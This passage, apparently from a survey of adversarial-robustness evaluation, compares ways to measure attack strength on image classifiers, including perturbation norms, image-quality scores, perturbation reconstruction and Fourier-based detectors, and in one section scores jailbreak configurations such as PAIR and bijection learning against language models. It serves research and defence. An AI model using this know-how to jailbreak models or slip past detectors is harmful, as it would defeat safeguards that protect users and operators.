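These summaries can disagree. Suppose two attacks each look for the smallest successful perturbation on the same five images, all of which the model classifies correctly without perturbation.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful sizes | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 |
| Success rate at 0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate at 0.06 | 60% | 100% |
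| Median size | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Area under the accuracy curve | 0.068 | 0.038 |

Attack A looks stronger at a budget of 0.03 and by the median, while attack B looks stronger at 0.06 and by the area. The area equals the average of the five sizes, so the two images on which attack A needed large changes raise it, but the median does not depend on how large those changes were.

Cinà and colleagues point out that the area depends on a model's accuracy before any attack, so comparing models by area is unfair. If a second model got the fifth image wrong from the start, that image would contribute a size of zero, and the area for attack B would fall from 0.038 to 0.026 even if the attack worked as before on the other four images. A more accurate model can therefore have a larger area without being harder to attack on the images that both models classify correctly.

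A single threshold can also make an effective attack look useless. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) ranked 192 L2 attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier by the budget each needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool reduced accuracy sharply at a tiny budget but never got it below 1%, so its required budget was counted as infinite and it ranked 136th.

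### When no single attacker can be assumed

A defender who doesn't know the attack can't pick one method and use its curve. Sheatsley and colleagues took existing attacks apart and recombined their components into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these on seven data sets, covering images, phishing pages, malware and network intrusions, and found that no attack was best at every budget.

They therefore define the Pareto Ensemble Attack, a theoretical attack that uses whichever tested attack lowers the model's accuracy the most at each budget. Its curve, the lower envelope, is the same kind of reference curve that Cinà and colleagues use. For attacks A and B above, the envelope follows A at a budget of 0.03 and B from 0.05 upwards, and the area under it is 0.034. An attack's score is the area between its curve and this envelope, and lower is better. Attack B scores 0.038 − 0.034 =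 0.004 and attack A scores 0.034.

A budget in this scheme can include computing time as well as perturbation size. Sheatsley and colleagues add θ times the computing time to the perturbation's norm, where θ expresses how much the attacker cares about speed. When θ = 0, the budget includes only perturbation size.

Which attacks worked best depended heavily on the setting. Rankings were fairly stable within one norm but not between norms, and the ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, did not hold for any other data set. On the handwritten digits, the ten best L2 attacks on a standard model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a model trained to resist attacks, compared with about 288 expected for ten attacks picked at random. A candidate measure that tracks success for the leading attacks on one model may therefore fail on another.

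The envelope covers only the attacks that someone has tested, so an unknown attack could fall below it. The study also covered only white-box, untargeted attacks.

For jailbreaks, uncertainty about the attacker includes uncertainty about the settings of a known method. In their paper against reporting a single configuration, Maple and colleagues propose two numbers to accompany the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

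VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate,

taken over all tested configurations. It is 0 if they all do equally well, and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
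| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

In the last row, a defender who saw only the best result would expect 17 of 100 requests to get through, while an attacker who tried every configuration would succeed on 43. Union Coverage allows a different configuration for each request, whereas the Pareto Ensemble Attack uses one attack for all inputs at a given budget.

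Maple and colleagues agree that researchers should report the best result, but note that different configurations succeed on different requests, so the best one understates what a persistent attacker can do. This is their answer to the objection that the best result is what matters because a real attacker would use the best configuration. To the objection that testing many configurations takes too many resources, they reply that researchers usually run several anyway and could report all of them.

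Both numbers depend on the list of configurations. Adding nine useless ones to the first row would raise the VSM from 0.425 to 0.712 without changing the attack. Each configuration is another try, so Union Coverage, like any success rate over many tries, can rise but never fall as the list grows. With 36 configurations, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would credit about 30% of requests with a success even if all 36 responses were harmless. A fairer test of whether variety helps would compare the 36 configurations with 36 tries of the best single configuration.

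### Estimating success without the clean originals

Sometimes only the attacked inputs are available. If their correct labels are known, a researcher can measure the model's accuracy on them but can't tell which ones the model would have got right before the attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, use a surrogate, a clean data set that resembles the missing originals, and estimate the success rate as

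(accuracy on the surrogate − accuracy on the attacked set) / accuracy on the surrogate.

A test of the estimate on 36 image models and 19 attacks for which the originals were available gave 684 comparisons. The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. The ranking of the models stayed consistent.

Estimating an attack's success rate from the drop in accuracy gives too low a figure when the attack also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 24 of those 80 and accidentally corrects 4 of the other 20. The true success rate is 24/80 = 30%. The model now gets 60 images right, so the estimate is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%.

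A poorly matched surrogate can make the estimate too high or too low. In this example, the estimate would be 20% if the model scored 75% on the surrogate, and 33% if it scored 90%. The small average error that Zimmerli and colleagues found may therefore not hold for a surrogate that is noticeably easier or harder than the originals. Their attacks were also mostly visible changes, such as geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, rather than perturbations optimised to stay small.

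The formula also assumes that every input in the attacked set has been attacked, which is a problem for an operator watching live traffic. If only half of the 100 images had been attacked, the accuracy would probably have fallen by about 10 points instead of 20, and the estimate would have been about 12.5%. A weaker attack on all 100 could give the same estimate.

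## The size of the perturbation, with and without the clean original

The size of the perturbation is the most common candidate measure of attack strength. Anyone who has both the clean original and the attacked input can compute it exactly. For one attack on one model, a larger size limit usually means more successes, but this relation can disappear when a comparison mixes attacks, models and data sets. An operator without the original has to estimate the perturbation, and the estimate can be close in size but miss the part that changed the model's answer.

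### Norms and image-quality scores

Norms do not measure where in an image the changes fall. Some researchers describe perturbations with scores borrowed from image compression, where engineers use them to compare a processed image with its original.

The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of values n. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale:

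PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match. The four-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), which an attack turned into (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), has an MSE of 0.1/4 = 0.025 and a PSNR of 16 decibels. PSNR depends on the perturbation only through its L2 length. For images of one size, it therefore ranks perturbations exactly as L2 does, in reverse, and adds no information.

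Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern separately. Its predecessor, the universal quality index, has a simpler formula:

Q = 4 × σₓₓ′ × x̄ × x̄′ / [(σₓ² + σₓ′²)(x̄² + x̄′²)],

where x̄ and x̄′ are the average pixel values of the original and the attacked image, σₓ² and σₓ′² are their variances, and σₓₓ′ is their covariance. Identical images score 1. SSIM adds small constants to keep the result stable in flat regions, and averages it over many small windows.

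| Change to (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | L2 | PSNR | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0) | 0.316 | 16 dB | 0.67 |
| 0.158 added to every pixel | 0.316 | 16 dB | 0.96 |

The second change only brightens the picture and leaves its pattern intact, so Q is much higher even though L2 and PSNR are the same.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) measures how much a viewer could still learn about the original from the altered image. It splits both images into patterns at several scales and assumes the viewer's eye adds noise. Suppose one pattern has a variance of 15 and the eye's noise has a variance of 1. The viewer gets ½ × log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits from the original. If the attack adds noise with a variance of 4, the total noise is 5 and the viewer gets ½ × log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit. The VIF is the ratio of the second amount to the first, 1/2.

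### Predicting a detector's verdict from the size

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such numbers can predict which attacked images a detector will catch. They ran ten attacks, seven white-box and three black-box, in 222 configurations on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, and kept the 18,062 attacked images that fooled the target network. For each image they computed the four norms and eight quality scores, including MSE, VIF, the universal quality index and PSNR-B, a version of PSNR that also penalises blocky artefacts.

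They then ran two detectors on every image. MagNet rebuilds each input with a network trained on normal images and raises an alarm if the rebuilt version differs too much from the input. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's output on the input with its output on simplified copies, and raises an alarm if the outputs disagree.

Norms alone could not predict whether a detector would catch a particular image. One DeepFool image and one BIM image had L2 norms of 10.717 and 10.728, and their other norms were also nearly equal, but both detectors caught the BIM image and missed the DeepFool one. The researchers also found no useful linear correlation between any of these numbers and the detectors' results. They had more success with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, which they trained on 66% of the images and tested for accuracy on the rest.

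| Numbers given to the forest | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| L∞ | 0.761 | 0.785 |
| L2 | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| L1 | 0.836 | 0.832 |
| PSNR-B | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| All four norms | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| All eight quality scores | 0.936 | 0.949 |
| All 12 numbers | 0.937 | 0.947 |

Most of the gain came from combining several measures. The four norms together reached 0.912 and 0.915, and replacing them with the quality scores added only 2 to 3 percentage points.

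These accuracies probably overstate how well the method works. The 18,062 images came from at most 100 photographs, so each photograph appeared at least 180 times on average. A random split would put versions of the same photograph, made by the same attack, into both the training and test sets.

In a harder test, Puccetti and colleagues left one attack out of the training data and measured the forest's accuracy on that attack alone.

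| Held-out attack | MagNet | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | 0.948 | 0.756 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Elastic Net | 0.932 | 0.959 |
| Boundary | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| ZOO | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| NewtonFool | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| DeepFool | 0.662 | 0.708 |
| FGSM | 0.640 | 0.682 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.404 | 0.319 |

This second test reflects the situation of an operator facing an unknown attack. For Carlini-Wagner images, reversing all the forest's answers would have improved its results. The rule it had learned from the other nine attacks was mostly wrong for this one, and the operator could not have known that from the 12 numbers.

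The forest predicts detection, not success against the classifier, because every image in the data had already fooled the classifier. The paper describes the quality scores as capturing an attack's strength, where "strength" means the ability to evade these two detectors.

### The 2024 follow-up

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli returned to the question in 2024, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They hoped to group attacks with similar perturbations, success and detectability, so that a defender could test one attack from each group. This time they used 12 attacks, added a second network (ResNet50), and kept the failed attacks.

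To test whether size predicts success, the researchers trained a model on the distance scores of one attack and used it to predict the success of another. Most errors were close to zero on the paper's scale, the cosine distance, but most of the attacks nearly always succeeded, so a model could do well by always predicting success. On the smaller network, PGD, Elastic Net and NewtonFool all had success rates of 1.00, so a model trained on any of them had virtually no failures to learn from. The three models produced identical errors, to three decimal places, on every other attack. The researchers discard the PGD result for this reason, and the same objection applies to the other two.

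For detection, they replaced accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing. The change matters because the detectors caught at least 99% of PGD images and less than 4% of DeepFool images, so predicting the same outcome for every image from either attack would have been highly accurate.

Little of the earlier result held on this stricter scale. Only 8 of the 132 pairings of a training attack with a test attack scored above 0.3 on the smaller network. The best pairing was between two closely related query-only attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, which scored 0.70 and 0.64 depending on which was used for training. On ResNet50 they scored 0.23 and 0.41. Training on BIM predicted the detection of FGSM images with a score of 0.60 on ResNet50 but only 0.12 on the smaller network.

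Puccetti and colleagues concluded that defenders should not drop attacks from their tests because the perturbations look similar. Their results are also evidence against using distance scores to judge an unfamiliar attack. A rule learned on one attack rarely worked on another, and a rule that worked across attacks on one network could fail on a different network.

### Predicting success from the size

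The medical-imaging study *Beyond Attack Success Rate* examined the relation between size and success by computing how strongly the success rate correlated with three measures of the perturbation across 3,500 combinations of data set, budget, attack, source model and target model. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with L2 |
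|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.03 | 1 |
| PSNR | −0.04 | −0.92 |
| SSIM | −0.11 | −0.96 |

The three measures of the perturbation agreed closely with one another but were almost unrelated to success. The strongest correlation with success in either family of models was −0.17, for SSIM on convolutional networks.

The choice of data and attack mattered far more. On convolutional networks, the average black-box success rate was 52.8% for chest X-rays and 95.4% for skin images. An attack that combined the gradients of several models succeeded on 92.3% of black-box attempts, while the success rates of the other six were all within one percentage point of 81%.

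The study is weaker evidence than its scale suggests. It used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images. It also counts an attack as successful whenever the network misclassifies the perturbed image, even if it had already misclassified the clean one. If the networks misclassified many of the clean images, the success rate would be high at every budget, and no measure of perturbation size could predict it. This would also explain why a sixteenfold increase in the budget made so little difference.

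In other settings, the budget clearly matters. An attacker with a larger budget can use every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the success rate of the best possible attack can't fall as the budget grows. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the best accuracy that defended networks achieved against L∞ attacks fell from 84.6% to 12.9% as the budget rose from 1/255 to 32/255. Perturbation size can therefore track success when the attack and the type of model stay the same and the model does well on clean inputs. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't assume that it stays the same.

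### Making sizes comparable across unlike attacks

Norms are particularly misleading for attacks that don't add small amounts to pixels. Shifting the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The L∞ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible for pixel values between 0 and 1, although a viewer would barely notice that an edge had moved.

Kang and colleagues used eight attacks, each with its own size parameter ε, so an ε of 8 means something different for each attack. In three of them, ε limits the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the perturbation. Elastic warps the image, and its ε limits how far pixels move. JPEG alters the numbers stored in a compressed image file. Fog and Snow draw simulated weather over the image, and Gabor covers it with a striped texture.

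To put the eight attacks on a common scale, the researchers measured how well a defence built for each attack could resist it. The defence was adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images generated afresh during the training. For an attack A at size ε, the Adversarial Training Accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that any network trained against A achieves when A attacks it at that size. A lower ATA means a stronger attack. The calibration then has four steps:

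1. Find the largest ε at which a network trained against the attack does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this means coming within 3 points of 87%.
2. Find the smallest ε that pushes accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Compute the ATA at sizes between these limits, doubling ε each time.
4. Choose the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

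| Attack | Smallest ε (ATA) | Fourth ε (ATA) | Largest ε (ATA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 (84.6%) | 8 (66.9%) | 32 (12.9%) |
| Gabor | 6.25 (84.0%) | 400 (66.2%) | 1,600 (14.6%) |
| Snow | 0.0625 (84.0%) | 2 (65.6%) | 8 (41.2%) |
| Elastic | 0.25 (85.9%) | 4 (75.6%) | 16 (22.5%) |
| JPEG | 0.062 (85.0%) | 0.5 (72.8%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| Fog | 128 (85.8%) | 2,048 (68.4%) | 8,192 (64.7%) |

On this scale, an L∞ change of 8, a Gabor texture of 400 and snow of 2 are about equally strong. The match is poor for the largest sizes, where ATA ranges from 1.1% for JPEG to 64.7% for Fog.

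Kang and colleagues score a model by adding up its accuracies at the six sizes, dividing by the sum of the six ATA values, and multiplying by 100. An ordinary network scored 7.3 against the L∞ attack, whose ATA values average 60.5%, so its accuracy averaged about 4.4%.

Doubling the L∞ perturbation size in training from 8 to 16 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1, but lowered the average score against six attacks not used in training (L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) from 42.2 to 37.5. Testing with L∞ attacks alone would have missed this drop. Testing at a range of sizes also mattered, because a network trained on L2 perturbations seemed to resist small warps but failed on large ones.

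The calibration assumes that adversarial training works about equally well against every attack. If training goes badly for one attack, that attack looks strong. The scale also depends on the network design, fixed as ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, and on the training method, so a better method would change all the values.

Perturbation sizes that match in strength for specially trained networks may not match for others. The ATA values for the Elastic and L∞ attacks average 67% and 60%, but the paper's scores for a standard ResNet-50 imply an average accuracy of about 17% under Elastic attacks and less than 2% under L∞ attacks. The L∞ attack is therefore much stronger against an ordinary network.

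The method also requires running the attack many times, to train networks against it and to test them. The method can compare known attacks that have nothing in common, but an operator can't use it to place an unknown attack on the scale.

### Reconstructing the original and subtracting it

An operator who has only the attacked image x′ can try to recover the perturbation in three steps:

1. Produce an estimate x̂ of the clean original, for example by compressing the image or passing it through a network that removes noise.
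2. Subtract the estimate from the attacked image to get an estimated perturbation, δ̂ = x′ − x̂.
3. Measure the length of δ̂, or give δ̂ to another program that names the attack.

Since x′ = x + δ, the estimated perturbation is δ̂ = δ + (x − x̂), so every error in the reconstructed image carries over to the estimated perturbation. Suppose the reconstruction of the four-pixel image is (0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4). The estimated perturbation is then (0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0), with an L2 of 0.245 and three changed pixels. The true perturbation is (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0), with an L2 of 0.316 and two changed pixels.

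No reconstruction is perfect, so even a clean image gets an estimated perturbation. The length of δ̂ is meaningful only if it is well above the lengths the same method produces on clean images, and it may not be, because adversarial perturbations are usually small.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a network for the first step. They made 37,500 training images by running three attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner) on five image classifiers. In one of their experiments with PGD attacks, the true perturbations had an average L2 length of 20.60, and the average reconstruction error was 11.73. If a single perturbation had exactly that length and error, its estimated length could be anywhere from 8.87 to 32.33, depending on the direction of the error. The method recovers part of the perturbation but gives only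 a rough measurement of its size.

### Why a smaller pixel error can be worse

The obvious way to train such a network is to reward it for reproducing the clean pixels. Gong and colleagues tried this and found that it often failed to undo the attack. They compared it with two other methods on 28,000 test images, using three measures:

- the pixel error, which is the L2 distance from the reconstruction to the true original;
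- clean-label agreement, the share of reconstructions to which the classifier gives the same label as to the true original;
- attack agreement, the share of cases in which adding the estimated perturbation to the true original gives the same label as the real attack.

| Method | Pixel error | Clean-label agreement | Attack agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 9.32 | 42.80% | 71.97% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.19 | 86.64% | 72.47% |
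| CDD-RED | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |

The method with the smallest pixel error restored the clean label less than half the time. Denoised Smoothing, an existing defence that also trains for the right label on clean images, had twice the pixel error but restored the clean label twice as often.

The two-input model from earlier shows how this can happen. It computes the score 3a + 4b and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. The clean input (0.252, 0.036) scores 0.9. An attacker adds (−0.60, 0.20), which combines a harmful part, (−0.12, −0.16), with a longer, harmless part, (−0.48, 0.36), that doesn't change the score. The attacked input scores −0.1. Reconstruction A removes all of the harmless part and none of the harmful part. Reconstruction B removes all of the harmful part and half of the harmless part.

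| | Pixel error | Score of the reconstruction | Estimated perturbation | Its length | Its effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.9 | (−0.60, 0.20) | 0.63 | −1 |
| Reconstruction A | 0.2 | −0.1 | (−0.48, 0.36) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reconstruction B | 0.3 | 0.9 | (−0.36, 0.02) | 0.36 | −1 |

A's estimated perturbation has the smaller pixel error and almost the right length, but it has no effect on the model's output. B's estimate has exactly the right effect, even though its length is far off. This can happen because pixel error weights all directions equally, while the classifier is very sensitive to some directions and barely sensitive to others.

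CDD-RED, the method Gong and colleagues propose, therefore adds two goals to training. A classifier should give the reconstruction the same label as the clean original. It should also give the original plus the estimated perturbation the same label as the attacked image. The training images include cropped, padded and spliced versions, but only those that leave the classifier's labels unchanged. The method has a larger pixel error than plain denoising but better agreement on both labels.

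A method can restore the right label without recovering the perturbation. The researchers also tried running a PGD attack in reverse, pushing each attacked image back towards its true class. They gave this method the true class, the model and the budget, none of which an operator could be sure of having. Its best version restored 99.80% of the clean labels, but it moved the images back across the decision boundary by a different route. The resulting images were 27.53 from the originals on average, further away than the attacked images were, and the estimated perturbations reproduced the attack in only 4.80% of cases.

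### Attacks outside the training data

Gong and colleagues also tested CDD-RED on attacks that were not among the three in its training data.

| Attack | Clean-label agreement | Attack agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The three training attacks | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| AutoAttack | 94.58% | 88.39% |
| Feature Attack | 93.25% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein attack | 97.50% | 37.50% |
| Adaptive attack | 36.29% | 57.11% |

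The good result on AutoAttack is not surprising, because AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks, some of them closely related to PGD. Feature Attack makes an image's internal representation resemble that of another image. The Wasserstein attack limits how much brightness moves across the picture and how far, rather than how much each pixel changes. For these two attacks, the method nearly always restored the clean label but was much worse at reproducing the attack. The estimated perturbation lacked the real one's effect in more than a third of Feature Attack cases and most Wasserstein cases, and an operator who judged the reconstruction by its label would trust those estimates.

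The adaptive attacker knew the denoising network and designed perturbations to survive it, with an L∞ limit of 20/255. Clean-label agreement then fell to 36.29%. An attacker who wants to hide an attack's size could presumably target the estimate in the same way, although this experiment targeted only the label.

### Naming the attack from the estimated perturbation

Even a poor estimate of the perturbation may keep enough of its pattern to identify the attack method. Nicholson and Emanuele's approach subtracts a JPEG-compressed copy of the attacked image from the image itself, so the reconstruction step needs no training. Compression discards fine detail, so the difference contains much of the perturbation along with some real detail from the photograph. The approach still reached about 85% accuracy on 17 combinations of attack and budget.

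The subtraction clearly helps. When the naming network received only the attacked images, its accuracy averaged 54.84% and varied widely between training runs. The choice of reconstruction also matters. Compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from a random subset of its pixels, gave 55.39%, hardly better than no reconstruction. The JPEG quality setting made little difference, with accuracy of 85.05% at a setting of 75 and 84.49% at 25.

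Identifying the perturbation's size was harder than identifying the attack method. Most errors involved small budgets, particularly for the L2 version of PGD. Nicholson and Emanuele added budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for that attack to the original 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell from 85.05% to 72.11%, while accuracy with the true perturbation fell only from 99.4% to 97.18%. The true perturbations could still be told apart, so most of the loss came from the JPEG reconstruction. In practice, budgets can take any value, and a method that cannot reliably separate 0.2 from 0.3 gives only a coarse estimate of size.

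Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a system called REDRL to reconstruct the clean image and identify the attack together. It learned from clean images and five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, an adversarial patch, and the L2 and L∞ versions of Carlini-Wagner. One network reconstructs the clean image. A second identifies the attack from the attacked image and the residual, which is the difference between the attacked image and the reconstruction. The first network learns to match the clean image's pixels, its features in a separate network and its predicted label, and to produce residuals from which the second network can identify the attack.

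| Input to the naming network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image only | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Attacked image and REDRL residual | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Attacked image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |

The residual helped most on clean images. The network recognised only 12% of clean CIFAR-10 images as clean from the image alone, but all of them with the residual. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images in 200 classes, the results with the residual and with the true perturbation differed by about 10 points.

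These accuracies don't show that REDRL recovers the perturbation accurately. On Tiny ImageNet it identified 75.3% of DeepFool images from the residual, compared with 64.0% from the true perturbation. A good copy of the true perturbation should not do that much better than the perturbation itself. More likely, the reconstruction network learned to leave information in the residual that helps the naming network, since the training rewards this and gives the pixel match a weight of only 0.01. That would make the residual a less reliable measure of the perturbation's size.

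Both systems choose from a fixed list, so they must assign an unfamiliar attack to one of the classes they know. Gong and colleagues suggest instead estimating the new perturbation, running each known attack on the reconstructed image, and finding the known attack whose estimated perturbation points in the most similar direction. In their example, a PGD attack made on the classifier AlexNet matched a PGD attack made on VGG19, the most similar classifier in their library. This procedure names the closest known attack and measures the resemblance, so a low value could warn the operator that the attack is new. One example is not enough to show how well the warning would work.

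### From the perturbation to the attacker

With a reliable perturbation, an operator could also try to infer what the attacker believed and what each change cost. But Choi and colleagues proved that several explanations remain possible when the model is linear. A case with two inputs shows why.

Suppose an attacker believes the score is w₁a + w₂b and wants to lower it by changing a by δ₁ and b by δ₂, subject to a limit on c₁δ₁² + c₂δ₂², where c₁ and c₂ measure how hard a and b are to change. The best perturbation has δ₁ proportional to −w₁/c₁ and δ₂ proportional to −w₂/c₂. The operator can observe only these ratios, which stay the same if w₁ and c₁ both double. More attacks don't help separate w₁ from c₁, because the same attacker makes the same change to every input.

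The operator can separate beliefs from costs if one of them is known in advance, or if the model's gradient varies from input to input in a suitable way. For example, if the attacker believes that the score is k × a × b, the gradient is (kb, ka), and for small changes δ₁/δ₂ = (b/a) × (c₂/c₁). The unknown k cancels, so the operator can calculate the ratio of the costs, but needs a and b, the values of the clean original, to do so.

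Using a reconstruction in place of the original can lead to the wrong conclusion about what the attacker believed. If both inputs are equally hard to change, the true perturbation in the table of two reconstructions, (−0.60, 0.20), implies that the attacker believed the weights were in the ratio 3 to −1. Reconstruction A implies a ratio of 4 to −3, and reconstruction B implies 18 to −1.

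## Frequency and singular-value signatures of the attacked input

An operator can look for a signature, a statistical trace that an attack leaves in the attacked input, without reconstructing the clean original. Clean photographs have strong regularities, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and even a perturbation that nobody can see may disturb them. Detectors that look for these disturbances catch some attacks almost perfectly but do little better than chance on others that succeed just as often.

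### Splitting an image into waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row of N pixel values as a sum of waves. The coefficient for the wave that completes k cycles across the row is

F(k) = Σ xₙ × e^(−2πikn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1.

Each coefficient is a complex number a + bi. Its magnitude, √(a² + b²), measures how much of the wave the row contains. Its phase, the angle of the point (a, b), gives the position of the wave's crests. The squared magnitude is the energy at that frequency. The waves in a two-dimensional image run in many directions, but the calculation is similar.

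For four pixels, F(0) is the sum of the values and F(2) is x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃. F(2) has the highest frequency, because four pixels can't show a wave with more than two cycles, and F(3) has the same frequency and magnitude as F(1). For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4), the magnitudes of F(0) to F(3) are 1.9, 0.36, 0.7 and 0.36.

An attacker could add 0.1 to every pixel, or alternate between adding 0.1 to one pixel and subtracting it from the next. Both changes have an L2 norm of 0.2, and their other three norms are also equal.

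| Change | Where its energy lies | Change in score, weights (1, 1, 1, 1) | Change in score, weights (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | all at the lowest frequency | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | all at the highest frequency | 0 | 0.4 |

The constant change raises the image's lowest-frequency magnitude by 21%, from 1.9 to 2.3. The alternating change raises the highest-frequency magnitude by 57%, from 0.7 to 1.1, so it is easier to notice. Photographs generally have little energy at high frequencies, so changes there tend to stand out. But how much a change stands out depends on the clean image and doesn't determine its effect on the score, which depends on the model's weights.

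A perturbation can also remove energy. Reversing the signs of the alternating change lowers the highest-frequency magnitude from 0.7 to 0.3.

### SpectralDefense

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, tested whether a simple detector could find attacks from these magnitudes. They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images that a VGG-16 network classified correctly and paired only the successful attacks with their clean originals, which gave about 8,000 pairs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so it yields 3,072 magnitudes. For each attack, they trained a separate logistic regression, which weights and adds up the magnitudes, on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They repeated the test with phases.

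| Attack | Success rate | AUROC from magnitudes | Detection rate from phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.9% | 0.997 | 52.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 0.978 | 52.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 0.979 | 51.6% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.609 | 50.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.561 | 50.5% |

The phases did not help detect any of the attacks. The magnitudes revealed the first three, which had a fixed L∞ budget of 0.03, but hardly helped with the two that search for the smallest successful perturbation. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect and the only one that ever failed, so an attack with a faint signature is not necessarily weak.

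The signature is more informative within a single attack. When Harder and colleagues varied the budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD, attacks with very small budgets rarely succeeded and were also hard to detect.

A detector trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD also worked on the other two, with an AUROC of at least 0.973. This is unsurprising because all three attacks move pixels by the sign of the gradient and had the same budget. Transfer between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner gave AUROCs of only 0.553 and 0.593. The researchers did not test transfer between the two groups, which an operator facing an unknown attack would need.

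They also trained detectors on separate bands of coefficients. For BIM, the AUROC was 0.538 for coefficients 0 to 8, 0.980 for 8 to 16, 0.985 for 16 to 24, and 0.590 for 24 to 32. They concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies. But in a row of 32 pixels, the fastest wave has 16 cycles, and the coefficients above 16 mirror those below, just as F(3) mirrors F(1) in a row of four. If the bands follow the numbering in the paper's formula, the first and last contain low frequencies and the middle two contain the highest. Mirrored bands have similar scores for both BIM and DeepFool (0.503, 0.609, 0.626 and 0.507), which fits this reading.

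### Standard benchmark attacks are easy to see

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, mostly relies on AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that this setting is unrealistically strong because the changes are easy to detect. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that a detector missed. The detector in the results below is a random forest that uses the Fourier magnitudes of the input.

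| Attack | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

AutoAttack is unusually easy to detect only when compared with attacks that minimise the perturbation. PGD, which also has a fixed budget, was about as easy to detect as AutoAttack. Lorenz and colleagues report that lowering AutoAttack's budget did not close the gap with the attacks that minimise the perturbation.

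The paper's measure ignores false alarms, however. A detector that flagged half of all images at random would halve the success of any attack, and the forest did little better than that on DeepFool. The paper's F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, imply that the forest trained on AutoAttack also flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 34% of clean 32 × 32 ImageNet images, and few operators could accept the ImageNet rate.

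A candidate measure based on a frequency signature may look excellent against AutoAttack but reveal almost nothing about an attack that makes smaller changes.

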